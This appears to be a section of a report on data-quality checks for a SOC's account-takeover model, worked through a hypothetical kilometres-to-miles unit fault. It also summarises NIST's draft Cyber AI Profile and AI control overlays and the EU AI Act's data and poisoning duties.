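Suppose that on Sunday night the sign-in server team installs an update that changes distances from kilometres to miles. At six on Tuesday morning, a program checks Monday's batch. The batch passes all five declared rules and every signature is valid, but the mean distance is 12.4, which is below the band of 17 to 23.

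When a check fails, the program keeps the batch out of training and the baseline. Live scoring continues, because poor scores are better than none. The program alerts the data engineer on duty and copies the SOC. The alert contains the metric, its usual range, a few sample records and a list of recent software changes.

The engineer acknowledges the alarm at 6:15 and compares the servers. The distances on each server changed right after its update. The most common nonzero distance has gone from 300 to 186, which suggests the servers now record miles instead of kilometres. Meanwhile, an analyst in the SOC confirms that the update was planned and that the usual administrator installed it from the usual machine. The timing, the spread across servers and the access records all point to a fault.

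The update also contains security fixes, so the engineer doesn't ask the server team to reverse it. Instead, the engineer adds a line to the transformation program that multiplies each distance by 1.609. The program runs on data from one server first. By 7:40 the distances from that server look normal, and half an hour later the change is in use for all the servers.

The feed now works, but the alarm is still open because the model scored more than a day of sign-ins with the wrong distances. The model team corrects Monday's records and scores them again. The model now flags 1,009 sign-ins, up from 700 the first time. Analysts review the additional 309, find two account takeovers that the original scoring missed, and lock both accounts. The model team and analysts then repeat the process for the sign-ins from early Tuesday.

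By Wednesday, the mean distance has been back in its band for a full day. The model team releases the corrected batch for training, and the company keeps the original in case investigators need it. The data engineer adds the missing sixth rule, which checks the most common distance. The server team agrees to notify the others of any change to units. The engineer then closes the alarm and records it as a true alarm caused by a fault.

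The blocking rule depends on that last entry, which is easy to skip. After a year, the company can calculate what share of each check's alarms were true and use it as *p*. A check with only four alarms a year will give a very rough estimate, so the company may have to combine similar checks.

### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is preparing guidance that covers several of these steps. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general security framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the December text still appears to be the latest version.

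The draft consists mainly of tables. For each outcome in the framework, such as the monitoring of software and data, it suggests separate priorities from 1 to 3 for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

The tables on detection give top priority to monitoring computing systems and their data. For securing AI, this includes monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for hostile data or unusual behaviour. The tables recommend logging an AI system's network traffic separately, so investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event. Other recommendations are to combine logs from several sources, have people review AI tools' findings, and pass those findings to authorised staff with their context and a confidence score.

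The tables on response and recovery deal more directly with failed checks. Megas and colleagues ask organisations to:

- define in advance what triggers the return to an earlier version of an AI component
- record the version of the dataset and the settings used to train each model
- test backups of models and datasets for poisoning or drift before restoring them
- confirm that a restored system performs as expected, including its rate of false alarms

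The draft also warns that an older model may have the same weakness as the one it replaces, in which case the organisation may have to train a new one. This advice is sound, but the draft asks for rollback triggers without suggesting how to set them, and it often says only that standard security practices apply.

NIST's control overlays are meant to be more specific, each adapting the agency's large catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from data, as the takeover model does. The proposed controls include checking inputs, accepting them only from trusted sources and in approved formats, responding automatically when data fails an integrity check, having fail-safe procedures, and recording provenance.

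The outline lists these controls only by title, so it does not yet explain how to apply them to a feed. Its two examples are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants, and neither resembles a SOC. NIST planned to publish a draft of this overlay by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. The January outline appears to be the newest text.

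The overlays also rely on NIST's 2025 list of attacks on machine learning, which the agency is already replacing. In November, NIST (2026) published a new draft that focuses on attacks against AI agents. Comments are due by 18 December.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike NIST's guidance, the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties. Its main rules on data apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 10 requires the developer of such a system to manage its training, validation and test data properly. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also ensure that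 the input data it controls is relevant and representative.

The Act does not specify a drift threshold or a method for detecting poisoned data. It probably doesn't treat a model that only detects account takeovers as high-risk, but the model in NIST's recruitment example normally would be if a company used it in the EU.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems so that technical standards would be ready before enforcement, as Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.
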